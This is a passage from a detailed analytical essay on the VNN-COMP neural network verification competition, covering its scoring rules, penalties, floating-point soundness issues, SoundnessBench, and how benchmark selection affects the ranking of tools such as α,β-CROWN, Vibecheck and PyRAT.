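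If α,β-CROWN kept most of its lead on the 64-thread machine, the GPU could not be the main reason for its wins. If it lost the lead there but kept it on the A10G machine, the ranking would depend on the price of GPU time, and a change in prices could reverse it. If Marabou or nnenum caught up only after hours, results under the short time limits would not show a strength of their methods. That strength would matter much more to someone certifying a single aircraft controller, who can wait a week for a proof, than to someone checking thousands of images.

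## Whether the scoring rewarded the right answers

Even on fair hardware with fair time limits, a ranking depends on how the organisers turn answers into points. Since 2023, a tool's points on a benchmark have been

points = 10 × (right answers) − 150 × (wrong answers).

For each benchmark, the organisers express a tool's points as a percentage of the best tool's points, counting negative totals as zero. They then add up each tool's percentages.

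Every benchmark therefore has the same weight, however many instances it contains. The smallest in the 2026 regular track, cersyve, has 12 instances, which test whether small networks can guarantee that a controlled system stays safe. safeNLP, the set of queries about sentence classifiers, has 1,080. One right answer on cersyve adds 8.3 to a tool's total and one on safeNLP adds 0.09, so 90 right answers on safeNLP add as much as one on cersyve.

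A wrong answer cancels 15 right ones, so a tool gains on average by answering only if its answer has a more than 93.75% chance of being right. On a small benchmark, one wrong answer can reduce the score to zero. In 2025 CORA got 11 of the 12 cersyve instances right and one wrong, which gave it −40 points and therefore a score of zero. One wrong answer on cersyve would have put α,β-CROWN second in 2026, because it would have lost the 100 it scored there and it finished only 65.4 points ahead of Vibecheck. One wrong answer on safeNLP would have lowered its score by about 1.5 points.

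Because a benchmark score could not fall below zero, Agate's 661 wrong answers on safeNLP hurt its result no more than skipping the benchmark would have.

### NeuralSAT's 86 penalties

In 2026 NeuralSAT gave 963 right answers on safeNLP, or 89.2% of the instances, but also received 86 penalties. Its points were 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270, so it scored zero. Without the penalties it would have scored 89.2 and finished with a total of 1814.7, moving from fourth place to third, ahead of PyRAT's 1813.6. With even one penalty, it would have had about 1813.3 and stayed fourth. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck were far ahead either way.

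Ladner and colleagues count missing counterexamples together with incorrect results, so the penalties do not mean that NeuralSAT produced 86 false proofs. The best tools found 662 counterexamples on safeNLP and NeuralSAT found 573. The difference of 89 suggests that nearly all the penalties fell on properties that are false. On those, NeuralSAT either claimed a proof or submitted a counterexample that the organisers rejected.

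Rejected counterexamples seem a more likely cause of the penalties. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 the same version of NeuralSAT found 645 counterexamples on safeNLP, two fewer than the best tools, and received no penalties there. The organisers then tightened their check, requiring a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the allowed region. nnenum also went from no penalties on safeNLP to 54, though its code had changed.

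A program can easily miss the region by a rounding error. Suppose an input may be at most 0.1. A 32-bit program cannot store that number exactly and uses about 0.1000000015 instead. An attack that pushes the input to that value ends up slightly outside the region, and a checker that uses 64-bit numbers would reject the result.

The scoring penalizes such a near miss as severely as a false proof. An engineer would consider the false proof worse because it hides a fault in the network, whereas the near miss still points to a probable one.

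### ACT's 200 proofs

Another weakness in the scoring is that the best tool sets the scale, so one tool's reported results can lower the others' scores. On the small vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported verifying all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN verified 123, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63. ACT's result cut α,β-CROWN's score from 100 to 61.5 and Vibecheck's from 90.2 to 55.5.

A false proof would have been very hard to catch on this benchmark. Its proposers had removed every image for which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. No tool found a counterexample during the competition either, so a program that always answered "unsat" without reading the network would also have scored 100.

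Ladner and colleagues do not say whether ACT's answers are sound. They may be, since a strong attack had failed on every image. ACT's developers also say that their program compares its bounds with sampled runs of the network, which can expose some errors. But ACT did much worse on simpler networks. It verified 35 of the CIFAR-100 instances, while α,β-CROWN verified 127, and it received seven penalties on a set of 72 queries about distorted handwritten digits. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) notes that Marabou also verified 100% of the vision transformer instances in 2023, before the fault in its use of an external solver was found. ACT's result therefore seems more likely to come from a bug than from a better method.

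Something similar happened in 2025 on the CIFAR-100 image classifiers, where NNV reported 190 proofs out of 200 instances and α,β-CROWN reported 100 proofs and 29 counterexamples. NNV's lead reduced α,β-CROWN's score on the benchmark to 67.9, which accounts for nearly all of the 33.1 points α,β-CROWN lost that year. If NNV used its statistical method here, many of its 190 answers were not proofs.

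### The 2026 ranking under other ways of counting

The table shows recalculated regular-track scores for the top four tools. The third row removes every tool's penalties, which also raises the highest score on one benchmark. The fourth row also excludes penalties and gives each benchmark equal weight, but it scores each tool relative to the number of instances instead of the best tool.

| Way of counting | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
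|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official total | 2344.0 | 2278.6 | 1813.6 | 1725.5 |
| Without ACT's vision transformer entry | 2382.5 | 2313.3 | 1835.5 | 1745.2 |
| Without any penalties | 2361.0 | 2268.4 | 1809.6 | 1860.4 |
| Average share of a benchmark solved | 93.4% | 90.1% | 72.6% | 74.4% |
| Instances solved | 3,164 | 3,108 | 2,679 | 2,637 |
| Properties proved | 1,982 | 1,947 | 1,586 | 1,639 |

α,β-CROWN comes first and Vibecheck second in every row. Third place depends on the rule. It can even depend on two corrections at once: without ACT's entry and without NeuralSAT's safeNLP penalties, PyRAT stays third by about one point.

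So the formula did not decide the winner, given the answers that the organisers accepted as right. It is harder to establish whether they accepted the right answers, because every row is based on the assumption that the "unsat" answers are correct.

### Hidden counterexamples

The competition relies on tools to refute each other's proofs, so a false proof goes unnoticed when no tool finds a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues created SoundnessBench to catch such proofs, using networks trained with counterexamples they had planted.

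The researchers started with a set of artificial inputs and their correct labels. For half of the inputs, they picked a random point within the allowed distance and a random wrong label. They planted counterexamples by training the network to give the wrong label at these points while resisting PGD attacks around all the inputs, although these aims conflict. When the wrong label won by a wide margin, attacks found the point too easily, so they kept the margin small. Training against only the newest attacks tended to undo the network's resistance to earlier ones, so they trained against several recent rounds together. They discarded any planted counterexample that a stronger attack could find.

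The other half of the inputs have no planted counterexample, so a developer cannot assume that every property is false. The full collection has 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, including vision transformers. It revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, so verifiers of both kinds had produced false proofs that ordinary benchmarks had not exposed.

The competition's version in 2026 had 60 instances on two simple networks:

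| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 100.0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 83.0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39.6 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 26.4 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 26.4 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN gave six more right answers than Vibecheck but lost the benchmark because of one penalty. As with safeNLP, we cannot tell whether a given penalty came from a false proof or a rejected counterexample.

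These scores are odd for a test of soundness, because most of the points went to tools with good attacks. CORA and SuperSimple made no mistakes but scored under 30 because they found none of the hidden counterexamples. A tool that always answered "unknown" would be sound, yet it would score zero, the same as NeuralSAT.

The organisers also did not use the planted counterexamples to judge the answers. They counted a false proof as wrong only if some tool found a counterexample, and Ladner and colleagues list using known answers as something to explore in future. Neither of the two networks was a transformer, so this version could not have tested ACT's doubtful result even if ACT had entered it.

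### Contradictory answers that both earned points

In 2025 the organisers sometimes credited two tools for opposite answers on the same instance. On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 647. SobolBox, which is unsound, received credit in the official ranking for 795 proofs, at least 362 of them for properties that α,β-CROWN had refuted. It had only 21 penalties on the benchmark and scored 64.4.

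The scoring also credited contradictory answers on SoundnessBench. α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples on all 50 of that year's instances, while CORA received credit for 18 proofs and NeuralSAT for 12. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed a tolerance of one millionth in the check, all 30 proofs were penalized. SobolBox's score on safeNLP fell to zero, with 403 penalties.

The organisers rewrote the check for 2026 partly to prevent such contradictions. They run each counterexample through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and ignore the output the tool reported. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds its results, so its result on a borderline case may differ from the exact answer.

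The compromise still lets both the tool that proves a property and the tool that refutes it earn points when the counterexample's output only comes close to a violation. This seems to have happened at least once, on a new extended-track benchmark of 50 queries about adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 16. Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples, so each must have refuted at least one property that α,β-CROWN had proved, but none of the three received a penalty.

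We do not know who was right. If α,β-CROWN's proof was false and the tool had lost 150 points for it, its extended-track total would have fallen from 600.0 to 569.4. Vibecheck's would have risen from 574.0 to 576.0, and Vibecheck would have won the track.

### Why rounding can break a proof

The bound calculations behind GPU branch-and-bound are sound in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds each intermediate result. Suppose a network computes

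f(x) = (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216, for x between 0 and 1,

and we want to prove that f(x) ≤ 0.5. In exact arithmetic f(x) is simply x, so the property is false at x = 1. But a 32-bit number has only 24 significant binary digits and cannot represent 16,777,217. The computer rounds 1 + 16,777,216 back to 16,777,216. A verifier that bounds the network in 32-bit arithmetic therefore gets an upper limit of 0 and reports "unsat".

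A 32-bit program that runs this network also outputs 0, so the proof happens to hold for that program. It does not hold for software that merges the two steps before running them, because merging turns f(x) back into x. Whether a proof is right therefore depends on whether it is about the network as a mathematical formula or about a particular program on a particular machine.

Real networks rarely contain such large constants, but they add up thousands of products, and each operation can introduce a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A GPU may also add the numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. If a tool needs a lower bound above zero and computes 0.000001, the accumulated error may exceed that margin.

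To stay sound, a tool can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, as ERAN did, which made it much slower. It could also require a margin larger than the worst possible rounding error. Switching to 64-bit numbers would make rounding errors much smaller but not eliminate them, and on the A10G machine it would lose most of the GPU's advantage.

PyRAT's developers faced this trade-off. In 2025, when the tool ran without a GPU, they promised protection against rounding errors without qualification. In 2026, when it ran on a GPU machine, they limited the promise to calculations on the CPU. An "unsat" answer earns 10 points in either case, so the scoring gives teams no incentive to provide the stronger guarantee.

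No one knows how often rounding has produced a false proof, but there is no sign that α,β-CROWN's wins depended on such proofs. In 2025 the tool had no wrong answers on the regular track, with or without the tolerance, and in 2026 it had one. These counts include only mistakes detectable from another tool's counterexample or from a failed check of α,β-CROWN's own counterexamples.

### How SV-COMP checks its answers

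SV-COMP, the competition for tools that verify ordinary software, has dealt with similar problems for 15 years. Beyer and Strejček, in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, describe penalties about as harsh as VNN-COMP's. One wrong answer cancels 16 right ones of the same kind. A tool gets 2 points for correctly reporting that a program satisfies a property and loses 32 if the report is false. It gets 1 point for correctly reporting a violation and loses 16 if that report is false.

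But SV-COMP has an expected answer for every task, so a tool loses points for a false proof even if no other tool finds the error. In many categories a tool must also submit a witness, a file that helps another program, called a validator, check its answer. If no validator confirms the witness, a right answer gets no points but isn't penalized.

Under that rule, NeuralSAT would have lost no points for its safeNLP counterexamples that failed the check, and it could have finished third. Third place would be very close if proofs earned twice as much as counterexamples, as they do in SV-COMP. With 2 points for each proof, 1 for each counterexample, and no penalties or weighting by benchmark, α,β-CROWN would have scored 5,146 points in the 2026 regular track, Vibecheck 5,055, NeuralSAT 4,276 and PyRAT 4,265.

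SV-COMP also combines categories by the number of tasks in each, regardless of the best tool's score. Under that rule, a suspicious result like ACT's would still have helped ACT, but it could not have lowered any other tool's score.

Validators get 5 minutes of processor time to check a proof, while verifiers get 15 to find one. Until 2025 both had 15 minutes. Beyer and Strejček explain that the shorter limit should encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original task is to solve.

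Even so, SV-COMP does not check every proof. It does not support correctness witnesses for some categories, including those on arrays, floating-point numbers and several kinds of memory use. In those categories an answer only has to match the expected one. VNN-COMP could not simply copy that approach, because nobody knows the right answers to many of its hardest instances.

### What points for checkable proofs would require

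For GPU branch-and-bound, a proof could be a list of the final subproblems with the multipliers α and β used to settle each one. A separate checker would confirm that the subproblems cover the whole region, then calculate each bound once, without searching. In the earlier two-input example, the proof for the active half would be the split x − y ≥ 0 and β = 1. The checker would subtract x − y from 2x − y + 1.5, get x + 1.5, and confirm that this is at least 0.5 when x is at least −1.

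The bounds are valid for any permitted α and β, so the checker could accept the multipliers the GPU chose, even if rounding errors had affected the choice, and use exact fractions or safe rounding for its own calculation. The search could stay fast because only the check would need careful arithmetic.

The difficulty is the size of the proofs. On one small image classifier, β-CROWN explored about 510,000 branches per property, so a proof could contain hundreds of thousands of subproblems. The checker would also need evidence for the limits on each unit's input and for any cuts or final answers from a commercial solver.

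Ladner and colleagues cite three papers on generating proofs for neural network verification. Two have authors who also work on Marabou, and NeuralSAT's developers wrote the third. SMT-based verifiers may therefore be ahead in producing proofs, and a rule that awarded points only for checkable proofs could help them at first. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proofs come from specific verifiers and cannot test the soundness of the many other tools.

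The organisers could begin by asking each team to submit proofs for 100 of its "unsat" answers, chosen at random, with separate time limits for finding and checking the proofs. They would then publish how many passed. If nearly all of α,β-CROWN's proofs passed, its lead in proved properties would be secure. If many failed, or were too large to check, while a slower tool's proofs passed, the present ranking would overstate what GPU branch-and-bound can guarantee.

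The doubt about ACT would be easier to resolve. Someone could run the same version on the vision transformers in the full SoundnessBench collection. If ACT verified even one property with a planted counterexample, its 200 proofs in the competition would no longer be credible.

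## Whether the lead depends on image classifiers and on who chose the benchmarks

Researchers first tested β-CROWN on image classifiers, and its team has since proposed several of the competition's benchmarks. If the competition consisted mostly of image classifiers, or of problems that the winning team picked, an engineer verifying a network for a power grid or a drone could learn very little from the ranking. We can check whether the lead depends on either by sorting the benchmarks by type and by proposer and adding up the published scores again.

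### How many benchmarks are image classifiers

The count depends on a rule for borderline cases. I count a benchmark if a tool must show that an image classifier gives the right label to every image whose pixels each stay within a lower and an upper limit. That includes a set of indoor photographs whose pixel limits come from small camera movements.

Four benchmarks are borderline:

- a network that first distorts a handwritten digit and then classifies it, where the region covers settings of the distortion and not pixels
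- convolutional networks that classify malware
- an object detector
- ReluSplitter, which consists of older queries, mostly about image classifiers, and harder versions of them.

The table compares the first ranked edition with the three in which teams voted on a regular track.

| Edition | Benchmarks in the ranking | Image classifiers | With borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
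| 2024 | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| 2025 | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| 2026 | 24 | 8 | 12 |

In 2021 the only benchmarks that weren't image classifiers were the ACAS Xu aircraft networks and a set of database indexes. Bak and colleagues note that some of that year's image networks came from the 2020 edition, so the emphasis on images was there from the start.

The share of benchmarks that are image classifiers fell from three quarters in 2021 to a quarter in 2025, then rose to a third in 2026 because four of the eight benchmarks added that year are image classifiers. On the looser count, the 2026 share is half. Image classifiers are still the largest single group, but no longer a clear majority.

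### The 2026 scores without images

Ten of the 24 regular benchmarks have no image inputs. The table gives the scores that Ladner and colleagues published for each, followed by the sums for the other two groups. The group of six consists of the four borderline cases, SoundnessBench and a set of image generators.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.4 |
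| cersyve (safety of controlled systems) | 100 | 100 | 91.7 | 100 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a drone) | 100 | 100 | 10.0 | 0 |
| ML4ACOPF (power grids) | 100 | 97.1 | 58.8 | 70.6 |
| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 100 | 94.8 | 84.0 | 62.4 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 100 | 100 | 96.9 | 0 |
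| SAT ReLU (logical formulas) | 100 | 100 | 89.0 | 100 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Sum of these ten** | 1000.0 | 991.9 | 830.4 | 731.4 |
| **Eight image classifiers** | 760.9 | 691.1 | 497.1 | 527.7 |
| **Six mixed or borderline** | 583.0 | 595.7 | 486.0 | 466.3 |

PyRAT gets 83% of α,β-CROWN's points on the ten benchmarks without images and 73% on the other fourteen. α,β-CROWN therefore leads PyRAT even without images, but its lead is wider with them. On the ten benchmarks without images, PyRAT trails by 170 points, 131 of which come from the drone and power-grid benchmarks.

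NeuralSAT has about the same share in both groups, 73% and 74%. But it scored zero on safeNLP because of penalties, and without them it would have 82% on the ten.

The 2025 scores support the same conclusion. α,β-CROWN scored 800 points on that year's eight benchmarks without images, NeuralSAT 744.3 and PyRAT 636.4, according to Kaulen and colleagues' figures. PyRAT's share was 80% on these benchmarks and 77% on the rest, and NeuralSAT's was 93% and 89%.

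The sorting is debatable. For instance, the image generators take only five numbers as input, and the taxiing networks also contain an image generator. Moving the image generators in with the ten raises PyRAT's share only from 83% to 84%.

α,β-CROWN finished 65.4 points ahead of Vibecheck overall and 69.8 points ahead on the eight image-classifier benchmarks. On the other sixteen benchmarks, Vibecheck scored 1587.6 points and α,β-CROWN 1583.0. α,β-CROWN's first place in 2026 therefore depends on image classifiers, but only narrowly. It lost 17 points through its one penalty on SoundnessBench, and without that penalty it would have led on the other sixteen benchmarks too.

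More than half of α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck comes from a single benchmark, a set of 45 queries about traffic signs. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there and scored 100, Vibecheck found 22 and scored 61.1, and PyRAT found one and scored 2.8. No tool proved any of the properties.

These networks are hard to attack because they reduce many internal values to +1 or −1. A small change to the image usually does not change these values, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary PGD attack, which uses the gradient to choose each step, does not work. α,β-CROWN's team evidently has a better attack for such networks. This is a strength of the tool, but it does not show how well branch-and-bound proves properties.

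α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck share a basic design, so their order matters little for the dispute about methods. The tools with other designs matter more, and they score closer to the winner when we leave out the image benchmarks. nnenum, which ran without a GPU, earned 379.3 of its 489.3 points on the ten benchmarks without images. That is 38% of the winner's points there, compared with 8% on the other fourteen. NNV, which does most of its analysis on the CPU, earned 59% of the winner's points on the ten and 42% on the rest.

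So the emphasis on images partly explains why these tools rank low, but it cannot be the main reason, because both remain far behind on the problems that should suit them best.

### Who proposed the benchmarks

The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks: the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, the small vision transformers, the object detector, LSNC-ReLU, SoundnessBench, and NN4Sys, which it proposed with researchers at Northeastern University. No other team proposed more than three. The table shows the 2026 scores recalculated for several selections of benchmarks.

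| Selection | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The α,β-CROWN team's seven | 643.9 | 646.1 | 380.6 | 352.9 |
| The other 17 | 1700.0 | 1632.5 | 1433.0 | 1372.6 |
| Nine from people with no tool in 2026 | 900.0 | 858.2 | 738.2 | 669.6 |
| The 16 also in the regular track in 2025 | 1582.4 | 1592.3 | 1427.4 | 1300.4 |

Without the α,β-CROWN team's seven benchmarks, the top four stay in the same order. PyRAT's score rises from 77% to 84% of α,β-CROWN's, and NeuralSAT's rises from 74% to 81%. α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck does not shrink, because Vibecheck scored slightly more on those seven benchmarks.

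α,β-CROWN scored 100 on every one of the 17 benchmarks that its team did not propose. All 56 points that it failed to get in 2026 were on its own team's benchmarks, where it picked up the SoundnessBench penalty, found one TinyImageNet counterexample fewer than Vibecheck, and fell behind ACT's suspicious result on the vision transformers. If the team had been choosing problems in order to collect points, it chose badly.

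Most rivals do fall further behind on its benchmarks, however. PyRAT, for example, trails by an average of 38 points on the seven and 16 on the others. A team tends to propose problems it is already working on, so its tool can usually read the networks and has a suitable method ready. The other teams have only a few months to prepare.

Teams do not always do well on the benchmarks they propose. In 2026, CORA came eighth on its own team's image classifiers. SuperSimple came fifth on that year's new set of difficult image classifiers, which its developer Konstantin Kaulen had proposed.

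α,β-CROWN solved the most of the 60 queries in that set, even though Kaulen's selection worked against it compared with a random sample. To choose the queries, he ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 of them with a limit of 1,000 seconds each and sorted them by running time. From each of six networks he then took two queries that it had settled within 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three on which it had run out of time. Queries on which α,β-CROWN ran out of time therefore make up 30% of the benchmark, compared with only 5% of the original queries.

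The nine benchmarks proposed by people with no tool in the 2026 competition come closest to an outside test. Their proposers include Collins Aerospace, power-grid researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos, and the Marabou team, which had left the competition by then. α,β-CROWN scored the full 900 points on these nine, and PyRAT scored 82% of that. Linyi Li, one of the five proposers of the indoor-photograph benchmark, had co-written the GCP-CROWN paper, but all four leading tools scored at least 99 on that benchmark, so leaving it out would change little.

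If we exclude both the image benchmarks and those the α,β-CROWN team proposed, eight benchmarks remain. On these, α,β-CROWN has 800 points, Vibecheck 797.1, PyRAT 736.4 and NeuralSAT 669.0 (or 758.2 without its safeNLP penalties). α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck then comes from only two power-grid queries, and PyRAT has 92% of α,β-CROWN's points. A sceptic cannot get a better result from the 2026 scores by dropping whole categories. But much of the narrowing comes from benchmarks on which all the tools score close to 100, so it does not show that they are equally good.

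The teams' vote on benchmarks for the regular track also affected who won in 2026. If they had kept the 2025 set of 16 benchmarks, Vibecheck would have won by about ten points. PyRAT has 90% of α,β-CROWN's points on those 16 but only 51% on the eight that the vote added, three of which came from the α,β-CROWN team.

No single team chose which benchmarks counted towards the official ranking, and the six that the vote left in the extended track suited α,β-CROWN even better. Over all 30 benchmarks, it has 2944.0 points to Vibecheck's 2852.6, a bigger lead than the official one.

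### Filtering out the easy queries

Proposers also influence the scores, less visibly, by choosing which queries to keep. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team picked images at random and then removed every query that plain CROWN could prove. They kept some queries with known counterexamples, about 18% of the CIFAR-100 set, so that these might expose unsound tools.

Figures from 2021 show roughly how much such a filter can remove. That year the same team proposed two smaller CIFAR-10 classifiers and removed only the images whose classification a PGD attack could change. Bak and colleagues report that on the first network, 54.8% of all test images withstood the attack, and plain CROWN could prove robustness for 26.9% of all test images. On the second, which used a smaller ε, the figures were 69.8% and 23.3%. CROWN alone could therefore have proved robustness for about half of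 the eligible images on the first network and a third on the second, all of which the later filter would have removed.

This spreads out the scores. In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved 160 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries and PyRAT solved 119, which gave PyRAT a score of 74.4. If the team had left in another 200 queries that plain CROWN can prove, and both tools had proved them all, PyRAT would have solved 319 to α,β-CROWN's 360 and scored 88.6. α,β-CROWN would still have led by 41 queries, but its lead in points would have been less than half as large.

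Whether to filter out easy queries depends on what the score is for. Queries that a method from 2018 can settle don't help researchers measure progress. But an engineer who wants to know how often a tool will succeed on a new network needs the easy queries too, and will find that the leading tools differ by less than their scores suggest.

The filter does not obviously favour α,β-CROWN. It removes queries that are easy for CROWN, the method α,β-CROWN is based on, and keeps the rest even if they are easy for zonotopes or an SMT-based verifier. However, simple bounds are not enough for the queries that remain, and α,β-CROWN's developers have spent years on that problem.

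Other proposers have made their benchmarks difficult in the same way. For its 2021 benchmark, the OVAL team set a separate ε for each image. It searched for the largest ε at which an attack still failed and the smallest at which a bound calculation without branching failed to prove robustness, then chose a value two thirds of the way from the lower to the higher. This nearly guaranteed that a tool had to do more than run a quick attack or compute one bound.

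### What the baseline solves

Kaulen entered SuperSimple, which does no branching and ran without a GPU, partly to find benchmarks that have become too easy. The table compares SuperSimple with the best tool on five sets of classifiers.

| Benchmark | Queries | Solved by SuperSimple | Solved by the best tool | Solved by no single tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 149 | 150 | 0 |
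| CORA team's image classifiers | 180 | 147 | 152 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 33 | 160 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 35 | 178 | 22 |
| New difficult image classifiers | 60 | 11 | 38 | 22 |

The last column counts the instances that the best tool did not solve, so another tool may have solved a few of them.

SuperSimple scored 99.3 on the malware classifiers and 96.7 on the CORA team's networks. The malware set can no longer distinguish leading tools, because one run of an existing library settles all but one of its queries. The CORA team's set still has unsolved queries, since the best tool left 28 open within the limit of half a minute each. But a verifier can beat SuperSimple by at most five queries there unless it solves some of those 28.

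SuperSimple proved nothing on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. The filter guaranteed that SuperSimple's CROWN stage would fail, but not its α-CROWN stage, whose adjustable slopes give tighter bounds. Either those bounds were still too loose, or the CPU could not compute them within 100 seconds on networks with 17 or more convolutional layers. Running SuperSimple on both sets on the A10G machine could show which explanation is right, and would cost at most about $34.

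These two sets still separate the leading tools well. NeuralSAT solved 137 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries and 136 of the TinyImageNet ones, while PyRAT solved 119 and 110. But both sets come from the same team and use similar networks, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

### Where the tools tie and where they differ most

On eight of the 24 regular benchmarks, the top four tools score within three points of each other. These eight account for five of the 530.4 points by which PyRAT trails α,β-CROWN overall. The ranking of the top four therefore depends almost entirely on the other 16 benchmarks.

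LinearizeNN is the clearest tie. Its networks steer a taxiing aircraft using four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the error in heading, and two numbers that vary the scene. Researchers at Stony Brook had approximated the controller with a set of linear formulas, each for its own part of the input space. A tool has to prove that within such a part the network's output stays within a fixed margin of the formula, or

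A·x + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + U,

where L and U are the lower and upper margins.

These queries are not trivial, since SuperSimple, which cannot branch, settled only 15 of the 60. But with four inputs, splitting works well whatever bounds a tool uses, which helps to explain why nine tools solved all 60. One of the nine was SobolBox, which is unsound, so a perfect score on this benchmark does not show that a tool proves its answers rather than guessing them.

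LSNC-ReLU has almost as few inputs, with six, and its network has only 275 parameters, yet it produces one of the largest gaps. It concerns a controller for a simplified drone. To show that the drone will settle at its target, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which gives each state an energy-like number. If V falls at every step, the drone must come to rest where V is lowest. Each query covers a ring of states with c₁ < V(x) < c₂, and a tool has to rule out a failure anywhere in it.

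α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 queries, 68 of them by proof. No other tool proved a single one. PyRAT found eight counterexamples and NNV nine, so both could at least run the network.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The region is large compared with those in image queries, and a tool may have to split it into an enormous number of pieces. Wizwand lists a search through 142 million subproblems for plain α,β-CROWN, which appears to have been on an earlier version of this benchmark. The time limit is under half a minute, and a GPU is very well suited to this kind of search because it can bound large batches of small cases.

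The origin of these networks is still a fair reason for doubt. The α,β-CROWN team trained the controller and the Lyapunov function with CT-BaB, which uses branch-and-bound during training to make the result easier to verify, so branch-and-bound's success on them is unsurprising. A controller trained another way might be too hard for every tool, or might suit a different one.

However, the team also removed an obstacle for its rivals. According to Brix and colleagues, the 2024 version modelled the drone's motion with sines and cosines, which many tools cannot handle. The team later replaced them with a small ReLU network, but α,β-CROWN was still the only tool to score on the new version in 2025. Vibecheck matched it a year later, which at least shows that the benchmark does not depend on a feature that only α,β-CROWN has.

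On the NN4Sys benchmark, PyRAT closed most of its gap to α,β-CROWN in one year. The benchmark's networks predict where a database entry is stored, how many entries a search will return, or what quality a video stream should have. A tool has to prove that the error stays within limits or, for some networks, that a larger input never leads to a smaller output. α,β-CROWN solved all 194 queries in both 2025 and 2026, while PyRAT solved 40 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. This increase accounts for 63 of the 199 points PyRAT gained on the benchmarks common to both years. Its 2025 result evidently reflected the state of the program more than any limit of its method.

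The power-grid benchmark, ML4ACOPF, is the strongest evidence against the view that the lead depends on image classifiers and on who chose the benchmarks, because it has no images and its proposers have no verifier in the competition. Its networks predict how to run a grid, and an added part uses sines, cosines and squares to calculate how far the prediction violates physical limits, such as those on voltage or line power. The proposers adjusted the queries so that a simple PGD attack would not easily find a violation.

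α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 queries, Vibecheck 66, NeuralSAT 48 and PyRAT 40. Support for unusual functions must explain some of this, because a tool without good bounds for a sine will struggle however well it searches. But SuperSimple uses the same library of bounds as α,β-CROWN and proved only 17 properties to its 62. With an average limit of ten minutes, the slower machine is unlikely to be the whole reason. Much of the difference probably comes from branching.

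### What a neutral choice of benchmarks could settle

α,β-CROWN leads PyRAT by an average of 22 points per benchmark and Vibecheck by an average of 2.7. If we treat the 24 benchmarks as a random sample of all the problems that somebody might want to verify, the standard error (the typical amount by which such an average would vary from one sample to another) is about six points for the lead over PyRAT and about two for the lead over Vibecheck. The lead over PyRAT is far too large to be due to chance in which benchmarks were sampled, but the lead over Vibecheck could well be due to chance.

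The 24 benchmarks are not a random sample, and a standard error does not measure bias in how people chose them. Measuring that bias would require benchmarks from somebody with no verifier to promote, such as an aviation regulator or a group of companies that use neural networks in their products. They would fix the number of benchmarks for each field in advance, use networks that engineers had already built, and write the properties before running any tool. They would also keep the easy queries and report separately on those that plain CROWN can prove.

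They should also publish half of the benchmarks before the deadline and hold back the rest. Teams could prepare for the published half as they do now. If a tool did much better on that half, the difference would show how much of its score came from preparation.

If scores varied as much as they did in 2026, about ten such benchmarks would be enough to confirm a lead as large as α,β-CROWN's over PyRAT. Separating α,β-CROWN from Vibecheck would take about 50, which would cost at most $900 per tool at six hours per benchmark and three dollars an hour.

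PyRAT earned 77% of the winner's points on the official regular track and 92% on the eight benchmarks that have no images and did not come from the α,β-CROWN team. Its share in future results would help show whether the choice of benchmarks inflated the lead. A share near 77% would mean that it had not, while a share near 92%, on queries hard enough to separate the tools, would mean that much of the lead had come from the kinds of problem that the competition happened to include.

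## Whether queries that suit logical search change the order

α,β-CROWN leads on most kinds of network, but a sceptic could object that few of the benchmarks reward what SMT-based verifiers do best, which is ruling out an impossible combination of cases and never trying it again. Four of the 2026 benchmarks are closer to that kind of problem, or have a specialised method that should do well on them. The table shows how many properties the leading tools proved on each, according to Ladner and colleagues.

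| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT ReLU (logical formulas) | 100 | 50 | 50 | 39 | 50 | 50 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 32 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| ReluSplitter (extra undecided units) | 120 | 96 | 96 | 70 | 84 | not entered |
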